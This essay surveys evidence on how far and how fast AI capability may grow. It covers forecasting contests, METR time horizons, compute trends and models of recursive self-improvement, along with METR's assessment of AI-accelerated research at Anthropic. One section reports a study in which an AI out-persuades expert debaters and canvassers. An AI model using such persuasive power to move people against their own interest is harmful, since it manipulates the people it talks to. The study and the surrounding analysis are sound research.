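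AIXI also cannot fully represent its own place in the world. Its hypotheses cover only environments that a computer could simulate. No computer can simulate AIXI, so those hypotheses exclude any world that contains it. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that deals with this.

AIXI is useful for the question of headroom mainly because nothing in the theory singles out the human level. Hall says that approximations of the prediction method behind AIXI can keep getting better, so no theorem can stop progress at a fixed point. Genewein and colleagues see a loose resemblance between AIXI and current AI, since pretraining produces a broad predictor and agents add planning. They think this gives some reason to expect present methods to go far, but call the arguments incomplete. The theory gives no estimate of how much computing each improvement would take.

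### A prediction about elections and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a testable prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people fall far short of the best possible performance in relatively few real tasks. Speed gives computers an enormous lead in chess, but most work does not need such speed. They think chance makes some errors unavoidable in many other areas, and that people there are already close to the lowest possible error rate.

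They name two such areas. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They say they have not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

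The forecasting argument can be put in numbers using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70 percent chance. A forecaster who always says 70 percent will average 0.21, and nobody can do better without more evidence. One who always says 60 percent will average 0.22, so even a noticeable error raises the average only slightly. But a better analyst might find clues that divide these cases into two equal groups, with chances of 90 and 50 percent, which would lower the average to 0.17. Error that looks unavoidable may therefore be partly a failure to find or use evidence.

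### Forecasting contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters it picks for their track records. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

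The bots have also caught up in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions on matters such as elections in Nepal or a US attack on Iran. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, before the summer contest had finished, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Luck heavily affects the result of a single cup, but the bots have improved consistently enough to change the minds of some experienced forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had judged that language models could not compete with the best people. He has now withdrawn that judgment, though he works with one of the AI forecasting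 companies.

The results on ForecastBench, a benchmark that adds new questions as events unfold, are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. These people last gave predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Dominus objects in *The Copier Line* (2026) that on many questions the forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the leaderboard in August reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Two forecasters that merely stay close to the market price will look equally good.

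So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting stands, since AI has matched a trained team but has not meaningfully outperformed it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, describes their predictions as already false or soon to be false. For forecasting, only "soon to be false" is arguable. We would expect a tie if both sides had reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, but we would also see one for a season or two if AI were about to pull ahead. A steady lead for the bots over the next few seasons, particularly on political questions, would show that there was room to forecast better than the trained team.

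### Debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is stronger but fits the prediction less closely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

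The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI raised it 4.6 points more than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' average rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

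The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The tie suggests that the AI had won by giving people more information, which is a difference of degree. The gap might be smaller in speech, since someone talking at an ordinary 150 words a minute says about 240 words in 95 seconds. A team of debaters writing different parts of each reply might also close it, but the researchers did not test this.

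In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Giving money away is closer to acting against one's own interest than changing one's opinion of a policy, which requires no sacrifice. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted donation tests because people often give to charity voluntarily, so their exact prediction about persuasion remains untested. The reason they gave for it looks weaker, because skilled people were not close to the limit of what a text conversation can achieve.

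### What more intelligence yields

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask how much one more worker adds to a farm's output if the amount of land stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a brilliant physicist may be stuck for lack of data until someone builds a larger particle accelerator. Besides the need for data, the limits Amodei listed were the slowness of the outside world, the complexity of some problems, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as regulation and people's reluctance to change their habits.

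The return on greater capability depends partly on how well people already use the scarce input. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. A mind that could always tell which drugs would succeed could get at most about ten times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials. If nine in ten already succeeded, perfect judgment would raise approvals by only about 11 percent.

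Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a large but limited return. Better drugs could contribute to this speedup, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A trial that needs 4,000 patients to detect a weak effect needs only about 1,000 if the effect is twice as strong, though a trial that measures survival after five years will still take five years.

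## How fast capability is growing

Even if AI can become far more capable than humans, getting there might take one decade or ten. Researchers estimate the speed of progress by measuring the resources that go into AI development, mainly computing power, and by tracking how AI systems score on tests.

### What drives growth

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that doubles its number of chips and learns to train an equally good model with a third of the computation has six times as much effective compute as before.

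Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates. Better manufacturing has multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Researchers measure this last rate by counting the operations later methods need to match a fixed target, such as the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network.

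Together, the three rates multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 each year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 because each rate is uncertain. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so a company that can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. The true rate may be higher, since one recent estimate puts algorithmic gains for modern models at 6 times a year.

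If spending stopped growing, the other two rates would still combine to give growth of 4.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues use a rate of 4 times a year, which compounds to about a million times in ten years. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so today's abilities would become cheap even if no developer built a better model.

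Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability, which is a larger role than this multiplication gives it. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The industry's largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, a rate that would make them about 64 times as large after three years. Some of these Claude models were nevertheless the best in the world when they appeared. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

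The three factors also depend on one another, because some algorithmic techniques improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, developers would gain less from such techniques, so the rate of 4.5 times a year might not last. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

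### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what comes out. METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, and relies on expert estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to length. The curve has this form:

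chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 percent for a four-hour task and 20 percent for a sixteen-hour task. In practice, success varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

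In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After METR extended its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024. Annual growth had risen from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold. Faisal, citing the news outlet The Information, reports that METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

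The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. An error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it does not affect the growth rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 would change the date of a forecast milestone by only about four months. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

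### One scale from many benchmarks

Comparing models over several years is difficult because few of them have taken the same tests. An easy test can't separate strong models, and a hard one can't separate weak models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers:

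chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is a model's ability, b is a test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger has a 73 percent chance, and a model two units stronger has an 88 percent chance. Epoch AI's software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method works even when some results are missing. If an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test, the method can compare the old and new models through the middling one.

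Epoch AI's capability scale has arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, 24 points above GPT-5, which had been released fifteen months earlier. The record had previously been rising by about 14 points a year. Zero on this scale has no meaning, so a score of 174 does not mean that a model is 16 percent more capable than one that scores 150.

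A single benchmark can make progress look more sudden than it is. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 percent of a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By the formula above, a model whose ability rises steadily takes as long to get from 5 to 50 percent as from 50 to 95. Its score may stay below 5 percent for years beforehand, and can rise very little afterwards. The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months is fast, but FrontierMath Tier 4 cannot show whether mathematical ability is still growing at that rate.

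### Whether growth has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To test how well each curve predicted later data, and not just how well it matched the past, they fitted it to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one data point and repeated the test.

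On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted progress less accurately than two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

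Estimates of the size of the change also vary. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the growth rate of its index rose by 90 percent starting in April 2024, while the growth rate of the time horizon rose by only 40 percent, starting in October 2024. The two results are not fully independent, because both measures contain many tasks similar to those developers train for.

A possible explanation is that each company got a single boost from learning to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the models' rate of improvement about doubled only once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's later speedup may not need a new cause, such as the AI assistance that METR examined in its assessment of the company. It would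 also mean the boost could wear off.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the negative of the logarithmic score, which rewards honest forecasts, averaged over every token. It is also called log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this figure, which companies usually keep secret, for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own projects. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

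In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computing power grows, would lead us to expect the decline to slow instead.

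The figure of 7.1 depends on how one draws the lines. METR's range is 4 to 10 times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions two possible faults in the data: OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, perhaps without correcting for it, and the set of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

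A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model released around March 2026. Mowshowitz's reading of the data supports the first claim, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. If gw is right, the rate should drop back towards that average once OpenAI has applied its backlog of research. Anthropic's record offers a partial check. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

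Techkoll reports that two wider tests of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, do not bend at the same point. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that capability depends both on the base model and on how well the model uses a long series of output tokens. If the first improved faster in 2026 while the second improved more slowly, the total could have stayed on trend. They offered this only as a hypothesis, but there is good evidence that the second factor exists. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among downloadable reasoning models with equal loss, newer ones still improved on the index about half as fast as the best such models did overall. Pretraining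 loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast.

### The argument from extrapolation

Many predictions of AI that surpasses every human rest on extending these trends. The argument has three premises:

1. Effective compute will keep growing about as fast as it has.
2. More effective compute will keep producing more capability.
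3. The tests that record the growth measure the abilities that matter.

People find the extrapolation persuasive because it puts a one-year horizon well within the decade. A working year is about fifty 40-hour weeks, so an agent with a one-week horizon is between five and six doublings away from a one-year horizon. That takes about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or a little over three years at the old rate of seven months.

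### Money, power and data

Spending on computing cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for ten years. The industry already spends more than $100 billion a year, and ten years of such growth would raise that to about $950 trillion, roughly eight times the world's yearly output. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that continued growth will cost trillions of dollars after 2030, and that progress will slow if AI has not reached the human level by then.

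The following figures use Genewein and colleagues' three rates without rounding, and vary what happens to them.

| Over the next ten years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 32 billion times |
| Spending stops growing after four years | 130 million times |
| Spending stops growing after four years, and algorithms then improve half as fast | 5 million times |
| Spending stops growing now | 3.4 million times |
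| Only hardware improves | 58 times |

If funding is limited, growth falls far short of ten-billion-fold but could still be millions-fold, as long as algorithms keep improving. The amount of growth depends far more on that improvement than on investors' continued enthusiasm.

Electricity sets a similar limit. In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest constraint, ahead of chips and data. At fourfold growth a year, runs would reach that size six to seven years after GPT-4. Power is therefore a strong reason to expect slower growth in the 2030s, but a weaker reason to expect it sooner. Kaplan's figures weaken the objection further, because Anthropic's best models did not need the largest runs.

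Developers are shorter of text than of money. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate through practice in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a program can check the results, so a shortage of text may hardly matter for mathematics and software but could matter a great deal for work that only people can judge.

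Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about a thousand. They consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their limits by then.

### From computing power to capability

No law connects effective compute to capability in the way the second premise requires. Genewein and colleagues think the true relationship could be either of two extremes or anything in between. At one extreme, each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, so a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute brings one step a year. At the other, capability rises in proportion to effective compute, so it also grows tenfold a year. Scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, but simple ones have sometimes broken down.

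The relationship between computing power and time horizons has changed at least once. According to *METR Time Horizons*, both used to grow about three- to fourfold a year. From 2024 the horizons grew about tenfold a year, while computing power grew no faster than before. The post attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which at first used a very small part of each training budget. A company that devotes 1 percent of its budget to reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without adding computing power. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

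The post therefore predicted that progress would return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence that this had not happened by November, at least at 50 percent reliability. A commenter on the post argued that the horizon at 80 percent reliability had already returned to its earlier growth rate after o3. METR thinks the two horizons follow very similar trends.

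A steady exponential trend also doesn't rule out a later plateau, since the first half of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. METR tried fitting such a curve to its data and found it uninformative, because tiny differences in the early points led to very different ceilings. The trend is good evidence about the next year or two but much weaker evidence about 2036.

### What the tests leave out

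The third premise is the weakest. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR likens its human completion times to those of a newly hired contractor, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR (2026) adds that most months-long human projects involve collaboration, which its tasks do not. An agent with a three-year horizon on such tasks might still be unable to do three years of a real job.

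High reliability is hard to measure too. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If even 2 percent of them were faulty, no model could score above 98 percent, and the estimated horizon would be zero. Faulty questions also limit scores on older benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam, contain errors. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, close to the practical maximum of about 93 percent, so even much more capable models could barely improve on it.

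Work can also pass a test without being usable. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent agents wrote for a popular benchmark and that passed its automatic tests. This result is still better than the one from METR's 2025 trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where none of the passing code was usable as it stood, though the two studies used different tasks.

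METR tried to deal with these problems in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The old tasks were too short for current models, and METR had warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to time. If three experts each attempt a hundred 40-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six working years. By the time they finish, measuring a newer model may require tasks several times as long.

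The update also added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. OpenAI found a similar gap internally, where models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's easier, checkable ones.

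Tasks like these have to be scored by human graders, who may disagree, and there is no long series of past scores from which to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. The steepest and best-measured growth is in mathematics and programming, but a machine that exceeds every human across most kinds of work would also need the judgment that these newer tasks test. Progress in judgment could be just as fast from a lower starting point, or much slower, and a few ratings over one year are too little evidence to tell.

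## Whether AI-run research will make growth faster still

People have done most of the research behind AI's progress so far, but AI is doing a growing share. If better AI does better research, and that research produces still better AI, capability could grow faster than past trends suggest. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage, which has four steps:

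1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, and the first is just a definition. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A machine that is twice as good at design makes slower progress if the next improvement is three times as hard. Good also started with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so his argument doesn't cover how AI would reach that level. Modern versions start with AI that does only part of the research, which makes them more relevant to the ten-year claim.

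### When the loop speeds up

Economists who study research often use a simple model, which also works for AI software:

yearly gain in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is how much the software achieves with a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it is 0.5, four times the effort brings twice the progress. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, software that is four times as good improves half as fast in percentage terms.

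Research effort depends on hiring when people do the work, but when AI does all of it, effort can rise with software efficiency, A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then becomes A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β.

If λ − β is 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If λ − β is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

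| | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would take about three years and five months in total. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it for self-improving AI in 1985. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so at some point friction would slow the growth and bend the curve into an S-shape. They say nobody knows when that would happen for AI research, which AI has only just begun to automate.

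Even in the third column, a burst of progress is possible. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100 and λ were 0.5, progress would at first be ten times as fast, then slow down. That burst might be enough to make AI more capable than any human, even without an explosion.

### Estimates of λ and β

The history of computer chips gives one estimate of β. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up the doubling of chip density had come to require about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Density had grown roughly two-million-fold. If λ is 1 and growth stayed steady, A^β must also have risen 18-fold, which makes β about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, they put β at about 3. A loop would accelerate sharply if β were 0.2 but soon stall if it were 3.

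Estimates for software lie closer to the threshold of 1, which the ratio of λ to β must exceed for growth to speed up. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI put the ratio at about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These figures may also credit researchers with progress that came from greater computing power, which grew along with the number of researchers.

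### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. A common way to include this is:

research effort = labour^a × computing^(1−a)

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses 0.55 for a. If better software multiplies AI labour but the computing available for experiments stays fixed, growth speeds up only if 0.55 × λ exceeds β. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. If experiments needed no computing, the exponent would be λ − β, or 0.5, and ten doublings would take 3.3 years. When experiments do need computing, the exponent is 0.55 × λ − β, or 0.05, and ten doublings take 8.6 years. With β at 0.6, growth would slow down. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because better software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size, though useful experiments may have to grow as models do.

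The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in this formula it is exactly 1. If labour and computing have equal weight, and labour rises tenfold while computing stays fixed, research effort rises 4.3-fold with an elasticity of 2, 3.2-fold with an elasticity of 1, and only 1.8-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. In this last case, no number of AI researchers could more than double the effort.

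In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline version, labour replaced computing easily. In a second version, which accounts for the fact that experiments may have to grow with the leading models, labour could barely replace computing. Four companies over ten years evidently provide too little data to tell which version is right.

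Computing power is currently growing. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The computing bottleneck would matter most if AI took over the research after that growth had slowed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, people outside AI companies had little evidence about whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use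 of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

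The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the result fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

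Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. But Anthropic also had a slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it is.

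METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the acceleration. It is much less sure about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

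METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One could be the cause nostalgebraist proposes, a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that Anthropic got a year after OpenAI. He points out that OpenAI sped up similarly in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough then. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI, rather than a late boost, sustains the present pace, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

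### What the redactions hide

METR reports that Anthropic said the removed material "could accelerate other AI developers", and that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds.

An example from August suggests that much can depend on unpublished material. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up of its research at less than twofold. In an unpublished version of its report, the company said the figure was plausibly already above 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR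 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Salvaggio is more suspicious, describing METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. He notes that its report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a story about self-improving AI could raise the share price. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic's chief executive had also called in September for slower progress, and evidence of a speed-up strengthens the case for regulating his company. The company's motives therefore don't clearly favour a high figure or a low one, and the missing evidence is a better reason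 for caution than those motives are.

### Faster researchers

Measures of how much AI helps individual researchers give much higher numbers, but most of them are weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing. People are poor judges of their own speed with AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster.

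Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth the trouble before. Thomas Kwa of METR took this into account in a July note and still concluded that coding agents alone probably more than double a researcher's productivity.

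An experiment with random assignment is more reliable. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the study was a pilot, and a script's speed is unusually easy to measure.

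### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

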